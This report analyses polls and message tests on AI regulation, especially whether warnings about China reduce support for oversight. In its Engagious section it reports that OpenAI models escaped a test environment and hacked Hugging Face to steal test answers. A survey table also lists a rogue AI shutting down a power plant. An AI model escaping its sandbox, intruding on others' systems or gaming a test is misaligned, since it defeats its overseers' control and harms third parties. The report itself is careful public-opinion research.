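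This pattern has weaknesses as evidence. The sample contained only about 300 people under 30, and the older groups started with much larger leads for limits, so those leads had more room to shrink. Women also shifted more than men, though slightly fewer of them named China as the greater risk. The China questions probably reduced the lead for limits, but the true reduction could be well below 30 points.

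The 14-point shift toward rapid development is a net change, although America's New Majority Project described it as 14% of Americans changing their opinion. Some people may have switched away from speed while more switched to it, and the published totals are consistent with anywhere from 14% to 33% of the sample newly choosing speed. If many people switched in each direction, that would suggest that many had no settled opinion and might soon change their answer back.

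The sponsor, America's New Majority Project, had a political interest in the result. It says it is led by Gingrich 360, the company of the former Republican speaker Newt Gingrich, and offers "strategic messaging guidance" alongside its polls. But its advice on this survey was fairly restrained. In a note on how to use the data, it concluded that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development was still a minority position. Half the voters wanted limits even after hearing only one side of the argument.

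McLaughlin didn't specify the limits. Respondents who switched to speed might have been rejecting a pause, safety tests or no specific measure, and might still have wanted companies to protect their models. The survey tested only the race frame and didn't mention theft, so it can't confirm the fear that warnings about Chinese theft also push voters toward speed.

That fear is more plausible for older audiences. The two oldest groups moved furthest in McLaughlin's survey, and older voters were also the most supportive of cybersecurity rules against foreign governments in AIPI's June 2026 survey. Older voters who respond to an advocate's warning about Chinese hackers may therefore also be the most likely to respond to an opponent's warning about a Chinese lead. But concern about keeping America's lead doesn't have to mean support for deregulation. AIPI found in January 2025 that more people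 would protect that lead by restricting China than by speeding up American development.

### Build American AI's paid campaign

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has made the race with China central to its case. Fortune (2025) reported that at its launch the fund promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In April 2026, its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, were still presenting rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

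Build American AI, the fund's nonprofit offshoot, doesn't have to name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between October 2025 and the following spring, mainly to promote federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It has reportedly paid social media influencers as part of its campaign. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, citing a WIRED investigation, describes posts that promote American AI and warn that Chinese progress could endanger Americans' jobs, private data and national security. McLaughlin's respondents had heard nothing about jobs or data, so their answers are weak evidence of how well these posts work.

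According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, Build American AI ran ads asking people to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". By early March, the sign-up ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views, according to Google and Meta data. The group claimed more than 500,000 supporters, which is roughly a dollar of ad spending per claimed supporter.

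The spending shows what the campaign's backers believe about voters. They may have private tests that support the belief, but signing up doesn't mean that someone changed their mind, and the published numbers don't compare "beat China" with any other appeal. Some people who signed up may have thought they were asking for regulation, since other ads from the group told viewers that "Congress must act now" or asked them to support Trump's call for a national standard.

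Other influencers have used the language of dominance to defend selling technology to China. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share largely pro-industry articles. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. Most disclosed nothing, and Dowdell inferred the payments from tracking links that led to a marketing firm. One article described selling Nvidia chips to China as a step to ensure "American AI dominance". Most people in the American Compass poll wanted to ban such sales altogether, so the sponsors may have hoped that presenting them as part of a race with China would make an unpopular policy easier to accept.

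In congressional races, ads from Leading the Future's network and from its rival, which supports safety rules, often didn't mention AI, according to an analysis of more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). An ad for the Texas Republican Chris Gober praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but didn't explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The omission suggests that the ads' sponsors didn't see defending AI as a way to win votes. It doesn't prove that the China argument fails, because people who want to elect a candidate will use whatever message helps locally.

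By autumn, the industry faced a public that was angry about data centres and worried about jobs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI, which had about $50 million, had announced a campaign to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Most adults in September's Associated Press–NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, but nobody knows what that share would have been without a year of messages about beating China.

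## The view that messages about catastrophe, misuse or accountability work better

Americans support AI rules even without hearing about a foreign rival. Most Republicans in ARI's May 2026 poll wanted mandatory security testing even when the question named no rival state. About 80% of voters in a national survey by the Institute for Family Studies wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harming children. Young adults gave less support than any other age group to AIPI's cybersecurity requirements against foreign governments, but their opinion of AI has still worsened. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

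Some safety advocates conclude that they should leave China out of their messages. If most voters already want AI rules, a warning about China can win over only a few more, and it invites opponents to reply that rules would mean losing the AI race to China.

Support for rules can be shallow, though. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 presentation by a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. Advocates therefore want a message that makes people care about rules they already favour. Many now focus less on the direst forecasts and more on how companies behave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that labour unions and a conservative think tank had endorsed a declaration whose priorities included "Accountability for AI companies", without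 necessarily sharing the safety movement's most extreme fears.

### Making catastrophe believable

Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for clients, played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It held one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that one line of argument for safety rules worked with all four groups.

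The argument has four steps. The first covers problems people already know, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy. The second covers problems now emerging, such as an AI system that escaped its developers' control. The third covers the future dangers of people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to control others, and of AI threatening humans by itself. The fourth lists what the government should do because companies aren't taking safety seriously enough. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, laboratories would report worrying incidents, and companies would need a "kill switch". The list also includes tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

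In July, Engagious tried to make the catastrophic risks credible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Its general finding was that listeners saw the warnings as conjecture, and a warning from an executive doesn't point to an event that a sceptic could check.

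Between the two rounds, the full details of a real case became public. A group of OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack of its kind. Engagious replaced the executives with a plain account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as "sizable".

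The incident probably helped, but Engagious also changed other things in the script. In July, the claim that AI makes people dumber had not moved participants, because those who used AI didn't feel any dumber. The August script called AI dehumanising instead, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator*. The summary gives no dial scores or group sizes, so "sizable" is the firm's own judgement. Engagious also doesn't say who paid for the tests, and a sponsor that campaigns for safety rules would have had an interest in finding a script that worked.

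Participants' views of the policies may matter more to advocates than the success of the new script. In July, they supported all six interventions whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives still distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials could enforce them. Participants' acceptance of the policies didn't depend on a frightening story, though such a story may make people care more.

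Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Opponents of regulation hope people will reason this way, but most of these men wanted a binding international agreement.

"Most" of "some" conservative men in a few focus groups may mean three or four people, too few to support much of a conclusion. Most voters in McLaughlin's survey had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits. The two findings are compatible if the men were counting on inspections or penalties rather than trust, but Engagious doesn't say what they thought would make an agreement binding.

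Engagious also played participants a "techno-optimistic" script arguing against rules, and they disbelieved many of its claims about health, food production and the economy. The summary doesn't list a race with China among the script's arguments. Opponents of rules could write a more convincing script. Holtz and Hobson (2026) report in *FIR #533* that the consultancy FGS Global questioned more than 7,000 people in seven countries and that 37% became more positive about AI after hearing about its benefits.

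### Extinction against harms closer to home

The Engagious participants heard about jobs and children first and catastrophe later. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared such subjects directly. They wrote eighteen short messages of similar length, three each on children, existential risk (the risk of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times.

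When the researchers averaged the scores by theme, messages about jobs came first. Messages about children also did very well and varied least in their scores. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

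Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The explanations are plausible, but the test can't distinguish between them. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

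The researchers go further than their data allow when they call existential-risk messages "ineffective". Their method ranks eighteen messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them, including the lowest-ranked, worked. The researchers wanted to know what would lead people to act, but they measured which messages people found compelling. Respondents didn't say before or after whether they supported a safety rule, and nobody had to sign or send anything.

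Even the winning theme has a weakness here. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children might lead only to age limits for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope public anger over more immediate harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also cover catastrophic risks, but they accept that campaigners would have to deliberately connect the two.

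A British trial that measured willingness to act produced a similar result for extinction. Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder. On the group's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index compares the harms, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. The middling score for jobs suggests that a subject people find compelling won't necessarily get them to act, though the two studies also differ in country and design.

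A small pilot study by Wilson provides some evidence on the other side. People read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and afterwards 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson's figures cover only people who read the article, but a three-minute explanation may still increase support in a way that a single sentence about extinction cannot.

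The Engagious tests support the same conclusion, since listeners found catastrophe plausible when they could follow how it might begin. Trippenbach and colleagues also did their fieldwork nine months before the Hugging Face incident came to light, and existential risk might rank higher in a repeat of their study. However, having a real example doesn't guarantee a good advertisement. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched a campaign about extinction in November 2026, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objected that its video never explained why superintelligence would endanger anyone.

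### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

Misuse messages have had less testing than the others. The closest theme in the Trippenbach study was weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Older voters were also the most supportive of AIPI's cybersecurity requirements. A warning about terrorists might therefore reach much of the audience for the theft frame without suggesting a race that America has to win, but nobody has tested both messages on the same group.

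*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) provides a better comparison between misuse and other harms. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, in a national sample and in larger samples from six states, five of them Republican-leaning. For each of five cases, respondents said whether the AI company should face major fines or penalties.

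| What the AI did | Supported penalties, nationally |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for penalties was almost the same for a suicide, an act of terrorism and a system out of control. Respondents distinguished between serious and minor harms, so they weren't just approving every penalty. This suggests that mentioning loss of control doesn't reduce voters' support when the question is about one power plant and who should pay for the damage, though that scenario is much smaller than human extinction.

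The figures measure support for fines, which come after the harm that safety tests and security requirements are supposed to prevent. Toscano and Stone also left out theft. A sixth case, in which a company failed to protect its model and China copied it, would have allowed a direct comparison with the argument that concern about China wins support for security rules.

### Holding companies to account

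The power-plant case fits the accountability frame as much as the catastrophe frame. Accountability messages can address almost any harm, and pollsters have used them for harm to children, lost jobs and the power of billionaires. This range may explain some of their appeal, but it also makes the evidence hard to combine.

Toscano and Stone come closest to measuring its effect on votes. They told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate for the local seat in Congress held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power generation for data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers assigned the party and position at random.

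Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support in the states Trump had won most heavily, including among Republican-aligned voters. In Democratic-leaning states, Republican-aligned voters favoured candidates who supported preemption. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about their future votes "with a grain of salt". Respondents also learned what the candidate supported but not why. Industry campaigns defend preemption as a way to beat China, and the experiment didn't test whether that argument would have reduced the loss of support.

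Respondents to the same survey read quotations from public figures without being told who had said them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. David Sacks's appeal to help American companies win and remove red tape had less support, with 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. For Marc Andreessen's description of developing AI as a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. These figures measure only agreement with a statement. Moral discernment is easier to agree with than a programme of deregulation, so the pope's lead over Sacks is little evidence of which argument would persuade more people to support a rule.

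The Institute for Family Studies had publicly opposed preemption before it ran the survey. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and mention that some respondents complained of pro-industry bias. Those complaints show that some people disliked AI, but they don't prove that the questions were fair.

### Workers, profits and the Blue Rose poll

On 11 March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people from online panels to choose between two government priorities. One was to help Americans who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and benefits such as health care, even if this limits technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs.

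| Voters | Help for workers | Incentives to outcompete the world | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Harris voters | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Swing voters | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Trump voters | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Trump voters chose workers by two to one, even though the message was about limiting corporate profits. On another question, 55% of all respondents said technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24% would let them earn whatever the market allows.

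The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the presentation a Democratic messaging document and accuses Blue Rose of offering false choices, priming respondents with loaded language, choosing its figures selectively and testing a false claim.

ITIF is right about the choice between workers and incentives. The first option hurts the companies and the second hurts American workers, and few people will give up jobs to protect someone else's profits. A voter who wanted both competitive companies and help for displaced workers could only answer "not sure". The 58% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans would put workers ahead of winning a race with China. ITIF weakens its case a little by leaving the words about outcompeting the world out of its quotation of the second option, which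 makes that option look less attractive than it was.

The accusation of priming is weaker. ITIF objects to the idea that the economy is "rigged for the elite" and says Blue Rose treated the resulting 64% agreement as confirmation. That figure comes from a December 2025 survey, three months before the question on workers and incentives. Respondents to the December survey could instead say that things in America are mostly fair. Some of the language ITIF objects to is commentary on the slides, and the presentation doesn't show that respondents read it. However, Blue Rose doesn't give the order of its questions, so the March respondents may have answered other questions about job losses first.

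ITIF also complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and buried its most balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic. But both results appear on the same slide, under a heading that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF's related complaint about the cost of living is stronger. Blue Rose says voters see rising prices and AI as one threat, but it measured the two worries in separate questions and partly in separate surveys, so the connection is its own interpretation.

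The objection to the sample advertisement is correct. Its script claims that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and Blue Rose gives no source. But the false claim doesn't affect the 58% figure, because the advertisement comes from a separate exercise, in which the firm tested more than a thousand videos to see which ones increased support for Democrats. Blue Rose says populist videos about AI did better than those on other topics, but a video could help Democrats without making anyone more willing to require safety tests.

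People in Blue Rose's own political camp have also criticized its methods. Eschaton's *The Message Factory* (2025) quotes a news report in which critics ask who takes part in the firm's web panels and note that it doesn't share its methodology.

Even with a fairer question and a better sample, a large majority in favor of helping displaced workers would be weak evidence about AI safety rules. Funding new jobs and health care does nothing to secure a model or test it before release. The poll supports the narrower claim that voters want companies to bear some of the costs of AI, even when the question includes the word "outcompetes".

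### The British test of an anti-billionaire frame

British evidence on corporate power comes from Diffusion's *UK Compass*, for which YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025. Its author, Daniel Stone, says in *UK AI Compass Report* that philanthropists, not a client, paid for the work. Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. The first option won by 63.5% to 27.1%. It was backed by 90% of people intending to vote Green, 62% of Labour voters and 55% of voters for Reform, the right-wing populist party. Conservatives were almost evenly divided.

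Diffusion recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaires, because the idea appeals to both Green and Reform voters. But its question about billionaires measured agreement with a political outlook, and neither option, as Diffusion reports them, mentioned AI or a particular rule. When Diffusion asked about AI oversight itself, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and 10% trusted companies to manage safety voluntarily. That majority is larger than the one from the billionaire question, so the billionaire frame may be more useful for rousing people than for winning their agreement.

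Diffusion also ran dial tests with a national sample, which makes them more informative about the public than a few focus groups. Listeners rated five messages from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness as they heard them, and again after some thought. A message about keeping AI under human control scored lowest both at the start (53.9) and at the end of the script (66.1). In a focus group, one woman called the idea "scaremongering" and compared it to the panic over computers in the year 2000, and another said you could just pull out the plug.

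This message did better in the ratings after reflection. The most anxious group of voters gave it 77. Overall, a message that asked AI companies to get consent and pay for creative work came first with 75.4, and one about innovation and growth, which had started best, fell to last with 67.1. A message about an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems scored 72.7. Diffusion concludes that a message should name an actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. The results fit this advice but don't prove it, because the messages differed in subject as well as structure.

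A test by Diffusion complicates the advice to avoid talking about catastrophe. It compared two arguments for regulation, one about wealth and one about "takeover", with a case for innovation. Both won, and the takeover argument did slightly better with the most populist groups. If "takeover" meant AI taking over, messages about losing control may appeal to some people whom talk of billionaires doesn't persuade.

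### Comparing these messages with one about China

None of the American studies directly compared a message about Chinese theft or a race with China to one about catastrophe, misuse or accountability. Blue Rose came closest, but its question referred to "the rest of the world" rather than China, and it asked people to choose a priority instead of testing how a message affected them. Diffusion randomly varied a mention of China, but in Britain and on a different subject.

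| Study | What it measured | Comparison with a China message |
|---|---|---|
| Engagious | Reactions to scripts, with comments on policies | None. China came up in reactions to a safety script |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | How compelling messages were relative to one another | None |
| Toscano and Stone | Agreement with quotations, support for penalties and stated effect on votes | None |
| Blue Rose Research | Choice of government priority, and support for Democrats after videos | None naming China |
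| Diffusion | Agreement with statements, persuasiveness of messages and importance of British AI | China against the United States and a neutral wording |

Diffusion randomly divided its sample into three groups and asked how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. The first group's question ended there, the second's ended with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third's ended with "before China does". In the first group, 53% called it extremely or very important, compared with 63% when the question mentioned the United States and 55% when it mentioned China.

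With about 900 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points, so the effect of mentioning America looks real, but the two-point gap for China may not be. Diffusion argues that the China wording polarised people, because more called British AI "extremely important" (32%, up from 25%) and more called it not very important at all (10%, up from 7%).

Its claim that mentioning China backfires with the left is based on very few people. The share of 2024 Green voters who called British AI extremely or very important fell from 39% to 31%, but Green voters made up only about 6% of the sample, or about 55 people in each group. The rise from 53% to 69% among people intending to vote Reform is large enough to take seriously. In a parallel American study, Diffusion found that invoking China made working-class populists more supportive of investing in domestic AI and put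 off free-market business voters.

Both results are about building AI, not making it safe. Diffusion also asked about regulation in neutral, American and Chinese versions. The answers would be far more relevant here, but its text doesn't discuss them. In the question on British AI, the China wording had its strongest effect on people Diffusion calls Hopeful Regulators, who trust the government and want strong rules. The share of them who called British AI extremely important rose from 34% to 49%. Diffusion interprets this as a wish for robust institutions, but the question asked only about developing AI before China does, so the rise could equally reflect a wish to develop AI faster.

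## Whether people who worry about China want less oversight

Opponents of AI rules who warn of a Chinese lead assume that the more voters worry about China, the less oversight they will want. Respondents in McLaughlin's poll shifted toward favoring speed, but only after the pollster told them that slowing down could give China the lead. Without such a prompt, many people may not connect the two subjects. Pollsters can check this by asking about competition and oversight in separate questions, so that respondents can call both important.

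### RAND's three ratings

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel about AI competition and oversight. Respondents rated each subject from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports the answers on competition. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a conference paper by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), reports the answers on oversight.

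| What respondents rated | 6 or more | 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the United States being the world leader in AI | 72% | 37% |
| Concern if China were the world leader in AI | 72% | 38% |
| Importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems | 78% | 48% |

RAND doesn't report how many people gave high ratings to both China and monitoring, but the minimum can be worked out from the totals. Since 22% rated monitoring at 5 or less, at least 50% of the sample must have rated both at 6 or more. That is more than two thirds of the people worried about China.

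A 6 is a mild rating, though, and the totals don't show how the people most worried about China felt about monitoring. The 38% who gave China a 10 and the 48% who gave monitoring a 10 could in theory be entirely different people. The monitoring question was also easy to agree with. It described systems that rival or exceed human abilities and asked whether "a responsible entity" should oversee them, without mentioning drawbacks or a particular rule.

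### Whom worried people trust

RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". If worry about China makes people want less oversight, the most worried respondents should have been more likely than the others to choose "no oversight necessary".

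Sargent and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates how one attitude relates to people's choices when other things about them are equal. They estimated how the odds of choosing each answer rather than "none of the above" changed with each extra point on the rating scales. The table converts their estimates into percentages. For example, if 100 people chose the US government for every 100 who chose "none of the above", then among otherwise similar people who were one point more worried about China, about 114 would choose the government for every 100 who chose "none of the above". Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

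| Answer chosen over "none of the above" | Per extra point of concern about China | Per extra point of importance given to US leadership |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight necessary | (0%) | +31% |
| Private firms | +11% | +19% |
| US government | +14% | +26% |
| Public-private partnership | (+4%) | +28% |
| Multinational partnership | (−4%) | +18% |
| Foreign government | (+12%) | +27% |

People who worried more about China also trusted the US government and private firms more, but they weren't more likely to prefer no oversight. They seem to want Americans in charge of powerful AI. Opponents of regulation can take some encouragement from the result for private firms, since a voter who trusts companies to run advanced AI may see less need for strict rules. But the same voter could also want the government to inspect those companies, and the question didn't offer that answer.

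People who placed more value on American leadership were more likely to choose every substantive answer, including "no oversight necessary", and differed from others mainly in being less likely to choose "none of the above". The association was about as strong for oversight by the US government as for no oversight, so the result doesn't show that these people prefer fewer rules.

"None of the above" was the most common answer, which makes the baseline hard to interpret. Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of giving no opinion, but people may also have chosen it because they distrusted every organisation on the list, thought nobody should operate such systems, or wanted an option that RAND left out. Independent experts outside government and industry were the most trusted to regulate AI in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial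 Intelligence* (2026), a report from a progressive polling project.

Among RAND's respondents who chose an organisation or no oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. That can fit with the sample's strong concern about China, because a "multinational partnership" need not include China. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked about working with allies and found that most Americans favoured developing AI with other countries. Only 19% of Republicans preferred working independently.

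### Why the regression can't settle the matter

The regression describes correlations. A person with strong national loyalties may both fear China and trust the American government without either attitude causing the other. Hearing a warning about China might then leave the person's views on oversight unchanged, or change them in a way the regression can't predict.

The estimate of zero for "no oversight necessary" is also probably imprecise. Few people seem to have chosen that answer, since even very large differences between income groups on it were not statistically significant. In addition, the regression compares people who consider monitoring equally important. If worry about China led people to choose no oversight by making them value monitoring less, the estimate would leave out that effect.

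A more direct test would be to check whether people who worry more about China rate monitoring lower. RAND has the data for this, but neither publication gives the result.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough test of whether people who worry about China want less oversight. In February and March 2026, the centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel. 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on American competition with China over the next ten years, 5% expected a positive effect and 30% weren't sure. 8% said the government had done too much to regulate AI. Even if all of them were among the 43%, they would be less than a fifth of that group. The same is true of Republicans, of whom 40% expected a negative effect and 7% said there was too much regulation.

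This is encouraging for advocates of oversight, but both questions are imprecise. A "negative" effect on competition could mean America falls behind or the rivalry becomes more dangerous. And someone who doesn't think the government has regulated too much so far may still oppose new rules. Another 26% of adults, and 38% of Republicans, said the amount of regulation was about right.

### Comparing parties and age groups

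If caring about America's lead and wanting oversight were opposed, groups that cared more about the lead should want less regulation. Two surveys from early summer 2026 allow a comparison: the June survey of 3,488 adults behind Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and the second round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which covered 1,320 adults.

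| Group | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 74% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 64% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 67% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 70% |
| Democrats | 34% | 80% |
| Republicans | 54% | 58% |

The oldest adults were more than twice as likely as the youngest to consider American leadership highly important, yet they were almost as likely to want more regulation. Republicans cared more about leadership than Democrats did and were less dissatisfied with the amount of regulation, as opponents of regulation would expect. But Republicans are wary of regulation in many other areas, so their answers may have little to do with China. Most Republicans still said the government had done too little, and 9% said it had done too much.

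Comparing groups can mislead, because the older people who value leadership may not be the same ones who want regulation. Navigator Research also found in October that two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

Another study suggests that support for regulation depends more on how people see AI itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who considered AI risky or knew more about it agreed more, while political ideology made no clear difference. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The Chinese public's support casts doubt on the idea that only Americans worry about regulating AI, though it doesn't mean that Beijing would accept limits.

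### Valuing American leadership and fearing China's

People may want America to lead in AI because they expect great benefits from the technology, or because they don't want China to have it. In the RAND survey, ratings of American leadership and of concern about Chinese leadership had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly, but one answer gives only a rough idea of the other.

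RAND also found that people who said they were more familiar with AI tended to value American leadership more, after accounting for sex, education and age, but weren't clearly more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concludes that this worry comes from a broader view of China as a rival, not from fears about AI in particular. If that is right, a campaign that mentions China draws on feelings that many listeners had before they thought about AI, and those feelings don't imply a position on how to regulate it.

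Attitudes to rivalry and cooperation can also be largely separate. Researchers found in 2018 that support for cooperation on AI was almost uncorrelated with support for military investment in it.

### How a pollster can make the public look competitive

RAND said the public's answer to whether AI is a "must-win" competition was "a resounding yes", citing the 72% who rated American leadership at 6 or more. Fifteen months later, Pew asked nearly the same question and reported that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Opinion may have changed, but much of the difference could come from which answers each organisation included in its figure.

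The full answers make this easier to see. They appear in RAND's report and in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

| Answers counted as support for US leadership | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| RAND: 10 only | 37% |
| RAND: 9 or 10 | 44% |
| RAND: 8 or more | 56% |
| RAND: 6 or more | 72% |
| Pew: "extremely" important | 22% |
| Pew: "extremely" or "very" important | 43% |
| Pew: at least "somewhat" important | 77% |

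RAND's figure would have been almost the same as Pew's if it had counted only ratings of 9 and 10, and Pew's would have been higher than RAND's if it had included "somewhat important". Nobody can say which number on RAND's scale corresponds to "very important", so neither headline is wrong, but they give very different impressions of how much Americans care about winning.

The wording may also have mattered. RAND labelled the top of its scale "critical to U.S. national interest", which could attract patriotic respondents who have no strong opinion about AI. Pew asked how important leadership was, "if at all", which makes it easier to answer that it isn't important. In its question about China, RAND asked how concerned people would be if a rival had already taken the lead. People might be concerned about that without wanting the government to do much to prevent it.

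Asking people to rate a list of priorities avoids part of the problem because the same people judge every item on the same scale. In AP–NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, competing with China scored about thirty points lower than keeping AI under human control. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), protecting workers ranked about as high as human control. Most adults also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important, and about half said the same of technological innovation.

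RAND's gap between monitoring and concern about China was much smaller, at six points for a rating of 6 or more and ten points for a rating of 10. One reason may be that AP–NORC asked about the government's priorities, and people can want America to lead while expecting companies to do most of the work. Warnings about rogue AI had also become far more prominent by September 2026. That month, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults called guardrails for AI very important and another 17% called them somewhat important.

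Republicans in the AP–NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with other countries, but Labow reports that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. Republicans were less likely to think that AI was developing too fast (54%, against 76% of Democrats).

A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign also found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations whose members include actors, musicians and writers. AI threatens their jobs, and they would benefit from stronger copyright rules, so the campaign had an interest in showing that such rules are popular. Its finding agrees with the AP–NORC poll, which deserves more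 weight because no campaign with a stake in the answer sponsored it. Another limitation is that the artists' poll asked about technology in general, and some people who don't care who makes the best phones or electric cars may care who builds the most powerful AI.

### How much people think a Chinese lead would hurt them

People can worry about a Chinese lead without expecting to suffer from it. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,500 adults, conducted for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in late 2025. In it, 62% did not expect their own lives to get worse if China gained more power than the United States. Most of that group expected no effect, and 14% of all respondents thought their lives would become much worse.

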